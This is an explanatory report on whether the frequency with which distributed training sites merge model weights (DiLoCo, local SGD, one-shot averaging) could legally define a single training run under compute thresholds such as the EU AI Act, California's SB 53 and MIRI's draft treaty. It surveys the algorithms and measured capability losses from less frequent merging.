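# Synchronization frequency as a legal test for what counts as one AI training run

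## Why would a treaty have to say what counts as one training run?

Some governments, including the European Union and California, regulate artificial intelligence partly by how much computation a developer uses to train a model. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that would go further and ban training above a fixed amount of computation. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants an international halt to the development of superhuman AI.

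MIRI's draft treaty applies its limit to each training run. For most of the field's history, nobody had to ask where one run ended and another began, because a large run took place in a single data centre, on chips with very fast connections between them. Developers can now train copies of a model in several places and combine them every few minutes, every few weeks, or only once, when training is over. A treaty that caps each run therefore has to define whether this counts as one run or several. One obvious test is how often the copies synchronize.

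### What training computation measures

A modern AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights or parameters. A chatbot may have a hundred billion of them, which together determine the text it produces in response to an input. Training sets these weights, usually starting from random values. A program works through the training data in small batches. For each batch, it measures how far off the model's predictions were, works out which way to move each weight to reduce the error, and moves them all slightly. Each such update is called a step, and a long run can take hundreds of thousands of steps.

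The work in a step is arithmetic, and the unit for counting it is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: roughly, one addition or multiplication. (Chip makers use nearly the same abbreviation for operations *per second*, which is a speed. A FLOP total is more like the distance a car has travelled.) A common rule of thumb for language models puts the total at six operations per weight for every token of training text, a token being a word or a piece of one. A model with 10^11 weights that trains on 1.5 × 10^12 tokens therefore takes

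6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^12 = 9 × 10^23 FLOP.

Scher and colleagues calculate that sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would need about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24.

Regulators are interested in training computation because it rises with what a model can do. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article from *The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology*, explains that a model's prediction error falls predictably as developers add computation, data and weights, a pattern researchers call scaling laws. Practical abilities also improve, though less evenly. Early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 could do almost no arithmetic, and the ability appeared rather suddenly at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Computation is also convenient to regulate because a developer can estimate it before training starts and an outsider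 can check it afterwards. A high threshold also avoids burdening universities and small firms, since frontier training costs millions of dollars and usually requires specialised chips.

Training computation is only a stand-in for what a model can do. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given level of ability by a factor of about three each year. Fine-tuning and other improvements after the main run can add as much ability as a fivefold increase in training computation would, and in some cases more than a twentyfold increase would. Some specialised biology models take so little computation that a general threshold would miss them. Scher and colleagues say they would prefer to limit training by what the finished system can do, but they use computation because nobody can confidently predict that before training.

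### The thresholds that exist

A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a law or treaty imposes duties or a ban. These are the main ones, as of December 2026:

| Rule | Threshold | What applies above it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Duties to assess and reduce risks and to report serious incidents | In force; the Commission can impose fines since August 2026 |
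| California's SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | Duties to publish safety information and report critical incidents | In force |
| MIRI draft agreement | 10^24 FLOP | Ban | Proposal only |
| MIRI draft agreement | 10^22 FLOP | Advance approval and monitoring | Proposal only |

In the first two rows, a developer who crosses the threshold takes on extra duties. Under the EU AI Act's *Article 51*, those duties apply because regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" once its training has used more than 10^25 FLOP. According to the European Commission, fines can reach 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover. The 10^25 threshold is starting to look dated. MIRI's *Summary* of its draft cites an estimate that about 30 models had passed it as of 2025. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April for the regulatory news service MLex that experts and EU governments had urged an update,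 but that the Commission had not committed to one. California's law passed on 29 September 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). New York and Illinois have also enacted laws on frontier models, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with California's.

Under MIRI's much more drastic draft treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that forbids any training run above 10^24 FLOP. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, at about 3 × 10^24, had already crossed that line when the draft came out. Inspectors from both countries would have to approve each run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP before it started. A separate ban, at 10^23 FLOP, would cover further training of existing models. How training runs are counted therefore matters more here than under EU or California law. A developer who turns out to be above the EU threshold has to assess risks and file reports,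 but one above the treaty's 10^24 limit would have done something prohibited, and the state that permitted it would be in breach.

### Training in more than one place

Even inside a single data centre, a large model trains on thousands of chips at once, and the standard way to divide the work is data-parallel training. Each group of chips holds a complete copy of the weights and processes its own share of the batch. The groups calculate their proposed changes to the weights separately, average them over a fast network, and all apply the same average. The copies are therefore identical after every step, and the result is the same as if one machine had processed the whole batch.

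That averaging requires sending a lot of data. At two bytes per weight, one set of changes for a model with a hundred billion weights is 200 gigabytes, which takes nearly half an hour to send over a one-gigabit-per-second internet connection. Doing this at every step between distant cities is impractical without special links.

The alternative is to synchronize less often. In low-communication training, each site, meaning a group of well-connected chips with its own copy of the model, independently takes many steps on its own data, and the copies drift apart. The sites then merge their weights into one set, usually by averaging, and each continues training from the result. The number of steps between merges is the interval, written H in papers. When H = 1, the sites are in effect doing ordinary data-parallel training. If H is as long as the whole of training, they merge once at the end, and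 the merged weights are not sent back to them.

Methods of this kind, such as DiLoCo, the best known, have made long intervals between synchronizations practical. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, report that these methods often cut synchronization by a factor of up to 500. Their example is INTELLECT-1, a model with about ten billion weights that the startup Prime Intellect trained over the ordinary internet, using chips on different continents. The sites synchronized once every 38 minutes.

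Developers have good practical reasons to spread training across several sites. The largest runs draw well over 100 megawatts, and that much power is hard to find in one place, so OpenAI used several data centres to train GPT-4.5. But Kryś and colleagues also point out that the same methods would help someone split a run into pieces small enough to escape a threshold, a practice they call compute structuring. They are unsure how likely anyone is to attempt it.

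### Ten sites under one cap

Suppose a treaty caps each training run at 10^24 FLOP, as MIRI's draft does, and has no special rule for copies that train separately. A developer trains a copy of the same model at each of ten sites for 90 days. Each site uses 9 × 10^23 FLOP, as in the worked example above, which is 10% under the cap. Their pooled compute, the total across all ten sites, is 9 × 10^24 FLOP, or nine times the cap.

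The developer needs no unusual equipment or secrecy for this. Under Scher and colleagues' assumptions about chip efficiency, each site would need about 120 H100s, which would cost somewhat under $4 million at 2025 prices. Their draft would require any cluster larger than sixteen H100s to be in a declared and monitored facility, so inspectors would know about all ten sites. But they could count every operation correctly and still disagree about whether the developer had broken the cap. When asked for approval, they would not know whether they had received ten requests that they may grant or one that they must refuse.

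If the sites merge their copies of the model at every step, they are training one model in the standard way, and hardly anyone would call it ten runs. The copies never differ for longer than a step. Counted as one run, the training has used 9 × 10^24 FLOP, which violates the treaty.

If ten sites merge their weights once a day, it is arguable whether they are carrying out one training run or ten. The developer can say that each site trained within the legal limit and merely exchanged files with the others. An inspector can answer that from the second day onward every site was building on the work of the other nine, so no site's final weights came from its own 9 × 10^23 FLOP alone. Both descriptions are accurate, and a cap of 10^24 FLOP per run doesn't settle the question unless the treaty also defines a run.

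The developer's position is strongest if the sites merge their models only once, after day 90. By then each site has a finished model that is within the cap. Averaging the ten models, if each has a hundred billion weights, takes about 10^12 operations, a trillionth of the cap. An ordinary desktop computer with a large enough disk could do it in an afternoon. The training behind the averaged model still adds up to the same 9 × 10^24 FLOP as before, but it is hard to say when the violation would have taken place, because each of the ten runs was lawful and the averaging is too small for any threshold to catch.

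The sites use the same chips in all three versions and do practically the same amount of arithmetic; only the interval between merges differs. Still, copies that rarely merge may end up as a weaker model than one that trained as a unit. How much weaker is an empirical question, and the answer affects where a treaty should draw its line, since the reason for counting FLOP was to keep track of capability.

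Scher and colleagues favour numerical caps because they prevent disputes over how to interpret vaguer language, but this works only if the parties agree on what to count. Their draft defines a training run by its effect on a model's weights and doesn't mention merges, while the European threshold applies to the "cumulative" computation used to train a model. The two approaches could give different answers for the ten sites.

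No treaty of this kind is in force. MIRI offers its text as an example, and Scher and colleagues write that the political will to adopt it does not yet exist. The EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, promised in the autumn of 2026 to keep pursuing an international agreement on AI security despite American resistance, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*. A developer with ten such sites is therefore not in breach of any treaty. The problem for now is to draft wording under which two governments that distrust each other would reach the same count.

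## Why are frequent synchronization and a single merge the same operation?

The ten sites in the example could merge their copies at every step, once a day, or only after day 90. The same procedure covers all three cases, and a programmer can switch between them by changing one number. The procedure is easiest to follow in DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication training).

### One round of DiLoCo

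Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, divide training into rounds. A round goes like this:

1. Every site starts with the same weights, w.
2. Each site trains its copy for H steps on its own share of the data, without contacting the others. Site i ends up with weights wᵢ.
3. Each site subtracts the old weights from the new ones. The result, dᵢ = wᵢ − w, records how far each weight has moved.
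4. The sites average these changes. With k sites, the average is d = (d₁ + d₂ + … + d_k) / k.
5. An "outer" update applies the average change to the old weights. In its simplest form this is w_new = w + αd, where α is a number called the outer learning rate.
6. Every site receives w_new, drops its own copy and begins the next round.

If α = 1, step 5 adds the full average change, so the shared weights become the average of the sites' weights. A smaller α moves them only part of the way to that average, and a larger α moves them past it.

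DiLoCo's outer update also has a memory, known as momentum. It keeps a running total v of past changes, which fades a little each round. Acker, Becker and colleagues (2025), in *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?*, write the update as

v_new = μv + d

w_new = w + αv_new

where μ, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old total survives. Douillard and colleagues chose α = 0.7 and μ = 0.9. With μ = 0.9, a change that recurs in round after round builds up to ten times its size (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10), so the shared weights move faster in directions on which the sites keep agreeing. DiLoCo actually uses a refinement, Nesterov momentum, that gives the newest change some extra weight.

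Each site trains much as usual, with AdamW, the standard optimizer for language models. An optimizer is the rule that turns each batch's errors into changes to the weights. For every weight, AdamW keeps a running record of recent gradients, the slopes that determine which way to move the weight, and uses that record to scale the next change. In DiLoCo, each site's records stay at that site. Douillard and colleagues tried synchronizing the records as well, which tripled the data to send and brought no significant improvement.

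The main experiment had eight sites and a model with 150 million weights. Each site took 64,000 steps in 128 rounds of 500, and the sites exchanged data only once per round, every few minutes. The outer update took so little computation that it ran on an ordinary server without AI chips.

### The two ends of the range

Suppose that H = 1, that α = 1 with no momentum, and that the sites use plain gradient steps instead of AdamW. In a plain gradient step, site i calculates its gradient gᵢ, which lists how steeply the error rises or falls as each weight changes. It then moves its weights against that slope by a fixed fraction η, the learning rate, and arrives at w − ηgᵢ. The average over all sites is

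average of (w − ηgᵢ) = w − η × (average of gᵢ)

If each site takes one step and the sites then average their weights, they get the same result as if they had averaged their gradients and taken one step together, which is data-parallel training. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) pointed this out in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*.

With AdamW, the equality is only approximate. *Prime Collective Communications Library* (Keiblinger, Sieg and colleagues, 2025), which documents networking software from INTELLECT-1's developer, Prime Intellect, describes DiLoCo with H = 1 and α = 1 as "roughly equivalent" to data-parallel training, provided that the sites' optimizer records are similar, as they should be if the sites train on similar data. This is because each site's AdamW scales its step by its own record, and averaging separately scaled steps gives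 a slightly different result from scaling one averaged step. The difference could matter to someone drafting a treaty, because a developer could merge at every step and still correctly say that this wasn't data-parallel training in the strict mathematical sense.

The library's sample programs for data-parallel training and DiLoCo both use a routine named AllReduce. In the data-parallel program, the sites call it at every step to average their gradients. In the DiLoCo program, they call it to average their changes in weights after a number of steps that the programmer sets in a variable named InnerSteps. Keiblinger and colleagues describe DiLoCo as adjustable "on a continuum", from near-equivalence with data-parallel training to ever rarer communication, which slows learning.

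At the far end of that continuum, H is the length of the whole run, so there is only one round and the procedure stops after step 5. Since v starts at zero and there are no earlier updates to accumulate, momentum can only change the size of the one outer update. With α = 1 and no momentum, the result is the plain average of the finished copies. Douillard and colleagues note that DiLoCo in this case becomes "souping", a technique that averages several finished versions of a model into one.

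Stich (2018), in *Local SGD Converges Fast and Communicates Little*, describes the whole range with one formula. (SGD, or stochastic gradient descent, is training by gradient steps on random batches.) The formula contains a list of step numbers. Each site trains at every step, and the sites also average their weights at the steps on the list. In a four-step run, changing only the list gives data-parallel training with {1, 2, 3, 4}, a merge every second step with {2, 4}, and a single final merge with {4}.

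Researchers who merge finished models have reached the same conclusion. In a technique called task arithmetic, a developer fine-tunes a separate copy of one trained model for each of several tasks, multiplies the resulting changes by some factor, and adds them to the original. Tao, Mason and colleagues (2024) compared the equations in *Task Arithmetic Through The Lens Of One-Shot Federated Learning* and found that this amounts to one round of the procedure above. The outer learning rate α is the factor times the number of tasks, so four tasks and a factor of 0.25 give α = 1, which is a plain average. Researchers in the two fields now use each other's methods. For example, *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) tests a model-merging method, Iso-C, in DiLoCo's averaging step.

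### Two sites and one weight

Although the operation is the same at every interval, the results usually differ. A model with a single weight is enough to show why.

Let site A's loss (its measure of error) be (w − 2)²/2, which is lowest at w = 2, and let site B's loss be 3(w − 10)²/2, which is lowest at w = 10. B's loss has three times the curvature of A's, so it rises three times as fast on either side of its minimum. The goal is to minimize the average of the two losses, which is lowest at w = 8. This is closer to B's minimum than to A's because B's loss rises faster.

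Both sites start at w = 0 and take four plain gradient steps with a learning rate of 0.2. The gradients are w − 2 at A and 3(w − 10) at B, so each step moves A one fifth of its remaining distance to 2 and B three fifths of its remaining distance to 10. Merging is plain averaging, with α = 1 and no momentum.

If the sites merge at every step, A first moves from 0 to 0.4 and B from 0 to 6. The sites average these values to get 3.2, and both continue from there. The next three merges give 5.12, 6.27 and 6.96.

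If they merge every two steps, A goes from 0 to 0.4 and then 0.72, while B goes to 6 and then 8.4. The first merge averages these to 4.56. Two more steps from 4.56 take A to 3.64 and B to 9.13, and the second merge gives 6.38.

If they merge only once, A creeps up to 1.18 in four steps while B reaches 9.74, and the average is 5.46.

| Merges | Site A just before the last merge | Site B just before the last merge | Final merged weight | Average loss above its minimum |
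|---|---|---|---|---|
| After every step | 5.42 | 8.51 | 6.96 | 1.07 |
| After every second step | 3.64 | 9.13 | 6.38 | 2.61 |
| Once, after step 4 | 1.18 | 9.74 | 5.46 | 6.44 |

All three schedules use eight gradient steps in total, four per site, but the final weight falls further short of 8 the less often the sites merge. B's steeper curve should give it more influence on the result. It does when the sites merge at every step, because B pulls harder on the shared weight, whatever its current value. If B trains alone, it soon gets close to 10 and has almost nothing left to correct, and the merge then weights its result the same as A's.

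More training doesn't fix this. If the sites train to the end and merge once, A reaches 2 and B reaches 10, so the average is 6 however long they train. If they merge every second step indefinitely, the shared weight settles at 7.6. Only merging at every step brings it to 8. *The Limits and Potentials of Local SGD for Distributed Heterogeneous Learning* (2024) derives where the weight settles for quadratic losses in general. That point is the true optimum when the sites merge at every step, but it can shift when they merge less often, though less so at smaller learning rates.

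The gap depends on the difference in curvature. If the losses were (w − 2)² and (w − 10)², which curve equally, the target would be 6 and all three schedules would reach exactly the same weight, 5.22, after four steps. For a broader class of losses, *What Makes Local Updates Effective* (2025) proves that local SGD converges faster as the sites' losses become more alike in curvature. A developer who gives every site the same mix of text should therefore see a much smaller gap than the one in this example.

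Even with identical data, the random choice of batches makes the copies drift apart between merges. *Understanding Outer Optimizers in Local SGD* (Khaled, Kale and colleagues, 2025) gives the best known error bound for that case, with α = 1. Most of the bound depends only on the number of sites and steps, but one term also depends on the interval H. For a run of fixed length, that term grows as the cube root of H, so merging a thousand times less often makes it ten times larger, with no sudden jump at any interval. The bound assumes bowl-shaped losses, which real neural networks don't have, so we need experiments to measure how much less frequent merging hurts a real model.

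### Where the method came from

*Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to a 1993 paper by Mangasarian and Solodov. In *Parallelized Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Zinkevich, Weimer and colleagues, 2010), each computer trains alone from the same starting weights and the results are averaged at the end, a method now known as one-shot averaging. *Distributed Training Strategies for the Structured Perceptron* (McDonald, Hall and Mann, 2010) compares a single average with a version that sends the averaged weights back to every machine for another pass through its data.

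McMahan and colleagues at Google adapted the method for mobile phones and called it federated averaging. Each phone trains on its owner's data, which never leaves the phone, and a server averages the resulting weights. This took 10 to 100 times fewer rounds of communication than averaging gradients at every step. They already described averaging once at the end of training and synchronizing at every step as the two endpoints of one family of methods.

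Two years later, Stich analyzed local SGD, which uses plain gradient steps and simple averaging. Stich proved that for bowl-shaped losses, K machines that merge only occasionally can learn about K times as fast as one machine, as long as the interval between merges grows no faster than the square root of the run's length. The proof doesn't cover a single final merge. DiLoCo then combined federated averaging with AdamW for training within each site and Nesterov momentum for merging across sites. It used intervals of hundreds of steps, while most earlier work had used twenty or fewer. A treaty that listed the methods it covers by name would need to include all of these, and would probably fail to cover the next method developed.

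### Looking for a difference in kind

If the interval is only a matter of degree, a treaty might still draw a firmer line based on whether the sites began with the same weights. McMahan and colleagues trained pairs of small networks to read handwritten digits, each on its own 600 examples. Averaging their weights produced a network that performed badly if the two had started from different random weights, but considerably better than either network alone if they had started from the same ones.

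A shared start is thus nearly a precondition for averaging weights. But it can't be used to distinguish one run from ten, because data-parallel training, DiLoCo and a single final merge normally all have it. It is also too common to serve as a test, since thousands of unrelated people may fine-tune the same downloadable model. It might still help inspectors identify copies that somebody could merge later.

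Outer momentum is a better candidate for distinguishing repeated merging from a single merge, because a developer who merges once has no use for a memory of earlier merges. But federated averaging and local SGD merge repeatedly without it. Douillard and colleagues found that plain averaging performed poorly in their tests, and in *Unifying Local Communications and Local Updates for LLM Pretraining* (2026) momentum gave better results with up to 32 sites. A developer who wanted to stay outside a treaty might still accept worse results and leave momentum out.

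A momentum test would also wrongly catch developers who train in a single data centre. Charles and colleagues ran DiLoCo with one site, which had no others to merge with and periodically applied an outer update to its own progress. It still reached a lower loss than ordinary data-parallel training at every model size they compared, so developers have a good reason to use outer momentum there. The momentum is also easy to reset. *Outer-Momentum Restarting in High-Dimensional Two-Phase Optimization* (2026) finds that resetting it at regular intervals can keep training stable over a wider range of settings, which would give a developer an innocent explanation for doing so.

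The remaining difference is step 6, which returns the merged weights to the sites. A single final merge has no such step, so no site's training draws on the work of any other, and the averaging affects only the finished product. McDonald and colleagues found a mathematical difference between the two procedures for the perceptron, a simple classifier that always learns to classify its training data correctly if a flat boundary can separate the classes. They constructed four training examples and divided them between two machines. Each machine learned its own two perfectly, but no weighted average of the two results classified all four correctly. If the machines instead receive the average back and continue training, they are certain to classify all four correctly eventually.

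The guarantee depends on repeating the rounds for as long as necessary, so it doesn't show a difference in kind between one merge and several. After two merges, or ten, the shared weights may still make mistakes. An error bound that Tao and colleagues take from the theory of federated averaging also changes gradually. One of its terms is inversely proportional to the number of rounds, so going from one merge to two halves it.

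For a lawyer, the history of the weights may matter more than error bounds, and that history differs sharply between one merge and two. The ten sites together perform 10^23 FLOP a day. If they merge only after day 90, no site ever trains a model that has received more than 9 × 10^23 FLOP, which is under the cap. If they merge on day 45 and again on day 90, the first merge pools 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP. From day 46, every site is training a model that has already received four and a half times the cap, and an inspector could name the day the violation began.

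The rule would need careful wording. Counting merges isn't enough, because Zinkevich and colleagues averaged saved copies from many points in training only to measure progress, and never sent an average back. The rule also shouldn't require the sites to hold identical weights, because *Eager Updates For Overlapped Communication and Computation in DiLoCo* (Kale, Douillard and Donchev, 2025) describes a variant in which sites exchange changes but never hold identical weights. A developer with ten sites could also merge once, on day 90, and then fine-tune the merged model at one site. Training would continue on the pooled work of all ten sites, though nothing would go back to the other nine. A rule against any further training of merged weights would cover this case, while a rule about returning them to the sites might not.

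With such wording, a treaty could base a legal distinction on whether merged weights return to the sites, but that distinction would have very little to do with frequency. Sites that merge twice in 90 days already get merged weights back, so they would be treated the same as sites that merge at every step, and only a single final merge would be treated differently. Drafters who wanted a cutoff between those two, at a day or a week, would have to justify the number on other grounds, such as how much weaker the model becomes.

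## How much capability is lost as merges become rarer?

A cutoff at a day or a week would be easier to defend if models became much weaker when merges were about that far apart. Researchers have measured how the interval affects models in runs that merge repeatedly, at fixed intervals from one step to 2,000. Many report the model's loss on text it hasn't seen. Others report perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the loss and makes the same gap look bigger. At a loss of 2.7, a 1% higher loss is a 2.7% higher perplexity.

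### Eight sites, thirty steps apart

The broadest study is by Charles and colleagues, who trained models with 35 million to 10 billion weights on one, two, four or eight sites, with a merge every 30 steps. All runs of a given size used the same number of tokens in total, so eight sites together did no more computation than one. Up to 2.4 billion weights, the researchers also searched for the best learning rates and batch size for each combination. These are their results for eight sites, with a last column that the next few paragraphs explain:

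| Weights | Loss, data-parallel | Loss, eight sites | Penalty | Extra computation that would make up for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | 3.485 | 3.621 | 3.9% | about 120% |
| 180 million | 2.950 | 3.019 | 2.3% | about 60% |
| 550 million | 2.653 | 2.698 | 1.7% | about 40% |
| 2.4 billion | 2.326 | 2.351 | 1.1% | about 25% |

With four sites, the penalty fell from 2.0% to 0.3% over the same range. At 2.4 billion weights, two sites did slightly better than data-parallel training, because DiLoCo's outer momentum helps even when there is nothing to merge. Measured against DiLoCo on a single site, which has the same momentum, the eight-site penalty at that size is 1.5%.

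When Charles and colleagues trained larger models across four sites, with settings predicted from smaller ones, the results were still 0.18% behind data-parallel training at 4 billion weights and 0.29% behind at 10 billion. The power laws they fitted to each number of sites, however, imply that the penalty should disappear at roughly 4 billion weights for four sites and roughly 10 billion for eight. They didn't try eight sites above 2.4 billion.

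### What a one percent penalty is worth

Charles and colleagues don't convert these penalties into computation, but their figures make a rough conversion possible. They used 20 tokens per weight. By the usual rule of six operations per weight per token, a model with N weights therefore takes 6 × N × 20N = 120N² FLOP. Going from 1.3 to 2.4 billion weights multiplies the computation by

(2.4 / 1.3)² = 3.4

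and lowers the data-parallel loss from 2.460 to 2.326. If loss follows a power law between those two points, its exponent is

ln(2.460 / 2.326) / ln(3.4) = 0.046.

Eight sites ended at 2.351 instead of 2.326. The increase in computation that would lower the loss by that much is

(2.351 / 2.326)^(1 / 0.046) = 1.26,

or about a quarter more. The power law that Charles and colleagues fitted to all their data-parallel runs gives 25%, and the last column of the table uses that one.

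The eight-site run did about as well as a data-parallel run with 80% of its computation. If the ten sites in the earlier example lost the same share, their 9 × 10^24 FLOP would produce a model about as good as one from a data-parallel run of 7 × 10^24 FLOP, still seven times the treaty's cap. This is only an illustration, since their model would be some forty times larger than the biggest one anybody has tuned in this way.

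### Lengthening the interval

Charles and colleagues also varied the interval between merges, trying 1, 5, 10, 30, 100 and 300 steps. Merging at every step gave the worst result, but this was not ordinary data-parallel training because the outer momentum stayed on. From 5 steps upwards, loss rose with the interval, and it rose more slowly for larger models. They adjusted the outer learning rate for each interval but kept the other settings that had worked best at 30 steps, so they may have overstated the increase in loss at 100 and 300 steps.

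Two studies of models with 150 million weights tested the longest intervals. In the original DiLoCo paper, Douillard and colleagues tried intervals from 50 to 2,000 steps. Perplexity was only 2.9% higher at 1,000 steps than at 50, a difference of about 1% in loss, and merging more often than every 500 steps brought diminishing returns. In another test, merges were due every 500 steps, but each site missed half of them at random and continued training alone, which raised perplexity by at most 2.1%.

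Khaled and colleagues covered the same range with four sites and several outer updates. They also trained two models in the standard way. One used as much computation as a single site and reached a perplexity of 18.07, and the other used as much as all four and reached 16.89. A developer gains this difference by pooling four sites with data-parallel training, so it gives a scale for judging rarer merges. The table uses the best outer update at each interval, and the share in the last column is calculated from the perplexities.

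| Interval (H) | Merges in the run | Best perplexity | Share of the pooling gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 480 | 16.38 | more than all |
| 500 | 48 | 17.18 | 75% |
| 1,000 | 24 | 17.29 | 66% |
| 2,000 | 12 | 17.59 | 41% |

This comparison may be more relevant to the developer with ten sites than a percentage of loss, because the lawful alternative is a model from one site. Even twelve merges produced a clearly better model than that.

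The shares are somewhat inflated, because the data-parallel run put its extra computation into a batch four times as large, which isn't the most efficient use. Results from Douillard and colleagues show how much this choice can matter. Their DiLoCo run, with eight sites merging every 500 steps, reached a perplexity of 15.02. A data-parallel run with the same computation reached 15.30 with batches eight times as large, but 14.72 with the normal batch and eight times as many steps. Both are fair comparisons, and DiLoCo does better only in the first. The second data-parallel run takes eight times as long, though, so a developer in a hurry might not consider it.

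### More sites cost more than longer intervals

Studies often change the interval and the number of sites together, which makes it hard to tell what caused a penalty. The experiments in *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* vary them separately, for a model with 178 million weights and a fixed amount of computation. Data-parallel training reached a loss of 2.881. DiLoCo, tuned afresh for each interval, did as follows:

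| Sites | Interval (H) | Loss | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 30 | 2.950 | 2.4% |
| 8 | 60 | 2.957 | 2.6% |
| 8 | 120 | 2.976 | 3.3% |
| 8 | 240 | 3.008 | 4.4% |
| 16 | 30 | 3.005 | 4.3% |
| 64 | 30 | 3.195 | 10.9% |
| 128 | 30 | 3.355 | 16.5% |

Doubling the number of sites from 8 to 16 reduced capability nearly as much as making the interval between merges eight times as long. Increasing the number of sites eightfold reduced capability about four times as much as increasing the interval eightfold.

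Part of the reason is that the sites share a batch of fixed size, so each additional site leaves the others with less data per step and noisier gradients. The noise matters because each site's AdamW scales its own steps before the sites average them. More frequent merging can't remove the resulting mismatch with data-parallel training because, as Belilovsky, Horoi and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Inner Optimizers Shape Replica Scaling*, the mismatch can arise at the first step, before the copies have drifted apart.

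When each site brings its own computation, as in the ten-site example, the problem appears as diminishing returns from adding sites. Khaled and colleagues kept each site's workload constant and merged every 50 steps. Perplexity improved from 16.81 with two sites to 16.38 with four and 16.27 with eight, but sixteen sites reached only 16.25. Douillard and colleagues found a similar pattern when merging every 500 steps. Going from 8 sites to 64 used eight times the computation and lowered perplexity from 15.02 to 14.96. With these methods, a developer who kept adding sites of the same size would soon gain little, even though the pooled compute would keep growing.

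Better methods are already reducing these penalties. The same model-merging experiments include a variant, IsoLoCo, that evens out the averaged change so that a few directions don't dominate it. With eight sites, it cut the penalty from 2.4% to 0.3% at an interval of 30, but only from 4.4% to 3.8% at 240. With 128 sites, it cut the penalty from 16.5% to 9.7%. Belilovsky and colleagues replaced AdamW within each site and report up to 6% less degradation than existing methods at 96 sites. A legal threshold based on today's penalties would soon be out of date.

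### Training over the internet

Most experiments so far simulate distant sites inside one data centre, but a few groups have trained larger models across real distances. In *OpenDiLoCo*, Jaghouar, Ong and Hagemann (2024) trained a model with 1.1 billion weights on four sites. A data-parallel run with equal computation reached a perplexity of 10.52, compared with 10.76 when the sites merged every 125 steps and 11.14 when they merged every 500. A model trained with a single site's computation reached 11.85, so merging every 125 steps kept about 82% of the gain from pooling the sites' computation, and merging every 500 kept 53%.

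By the conversion used above, those gaps are equivalent to about a fifth and about two thirds more computation. The conversion is rougher here because it comes from models trained on a different schedule. In the same group's replication with 150 million weights and eight sites, merging every 500 steps barely affected perplexity, which was 13.73, against 13.68 for data-parallel training. Jaghouar and colleagues suspect that the larger model did worse because its batches were four times as large, so it processed four times as much text between merges. If they are right, the effect of a 500-step interval depends on the batch size.

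They also ran the larger model on machines in Canada, Finland and two US states. With merges every 500 steps, the sites worked alone for about 67.5 minutes at a time, the longest interval in clock time that any of these groups reports.

INTELLECT-1, the ten-billion-weight model from the same developers, trained across up to 14 sites and merged every 100 steps, which took 38 minutes. *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) describes its performance as comparable to that of ordinary data-parallel training. However, *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports that on seven standard tests it scored below Meta's Llama 2 7B, a smaller model trained in a conventional data centre. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of merging, since Llama 2 7B trained on twice as much text and used about 40% more computation.

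Covenant-72B is much larger, with 72 billion weights. Volunteers and paid contributors could join or leave at any time, and on average about 17 sites took part in each merge. The sites merged every 30 steps, which took 20 minutes of training followed by 70 seconds of communication. They sent heavily compressed changes. The outer update used no momentum, which confirms that a large run can do without it.

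Lidin and colleagues compared Covenant-72B with two centrally trained models of similar size, LLM360 K2 and Llama 2 70B. Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, against 65.5% for K2 and 65.6% for Llama 2. It scored lower than both on tests of common-sense reasoning such as HellaSwag, where it got 80.6% against 82.9% and 84.3%. These scores rule out a disastrous loss of capability, but they can't show how much the merging reduced it, because the three models were trained on different amounts of different data.

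| Run | Weights | Sites | Interval (H) | Time between merges | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Douillard and colleagues, DiLoCo | 150 million | 8 | 500 | A few minutes | Perplexity 15.02, against 15.30 for data-parallel with larger batches |
| Jaghouar and colleagues, OpenDiLoCo | 1.1 billion | 4 | 125 | About 0.3 hours | Perplexity 10.76, against 10.52 |
| Jaghouar and colleagues, OpenDiLoCo | 1.1 billion | 4 | 500 | 1.1 hours | Perplexity 11.14, against 10.52 |
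| Jaghouar and colleagues, INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | Up to 14 | 100 | About 0.6 hours | Below Llama 2 7B on seven tests |
| Lidin and colleagues, Covenant-72B | 72 billion | About 17 | 30 | About 0.35 hours | Close to central models of similar size |

The time for OpenDiLoCo at 125 steps assumes the same speed as at 500 steps. Covenant-72B, the largest of these runs, trained on 1.1 trillion tokens and used about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, less than half of what MIRI's draft treaty would allow.

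### Small differences in loss, larger ones in ability

A small rise in loss can accompany a larger fall in a particular skill. In *AutoLoCo*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a Llama model with eight billion weights on eight sites. With DiLoCo, merging about every 100 steps, the final loss was 4% higher than with data-parallel training. The DiLoCo model solved 15% of the problems on HumanEval+, a programming test, compared with 26% for the data-parallel model. The drop on a test of following instructions was much smaller, from 37% to 33%. In a model with about 550 million weights, Acker and colleagues found that DiLoCo's higher loss in the first stage of training seemed to limit how well the model did in the later stages that turn it into a chatbot.

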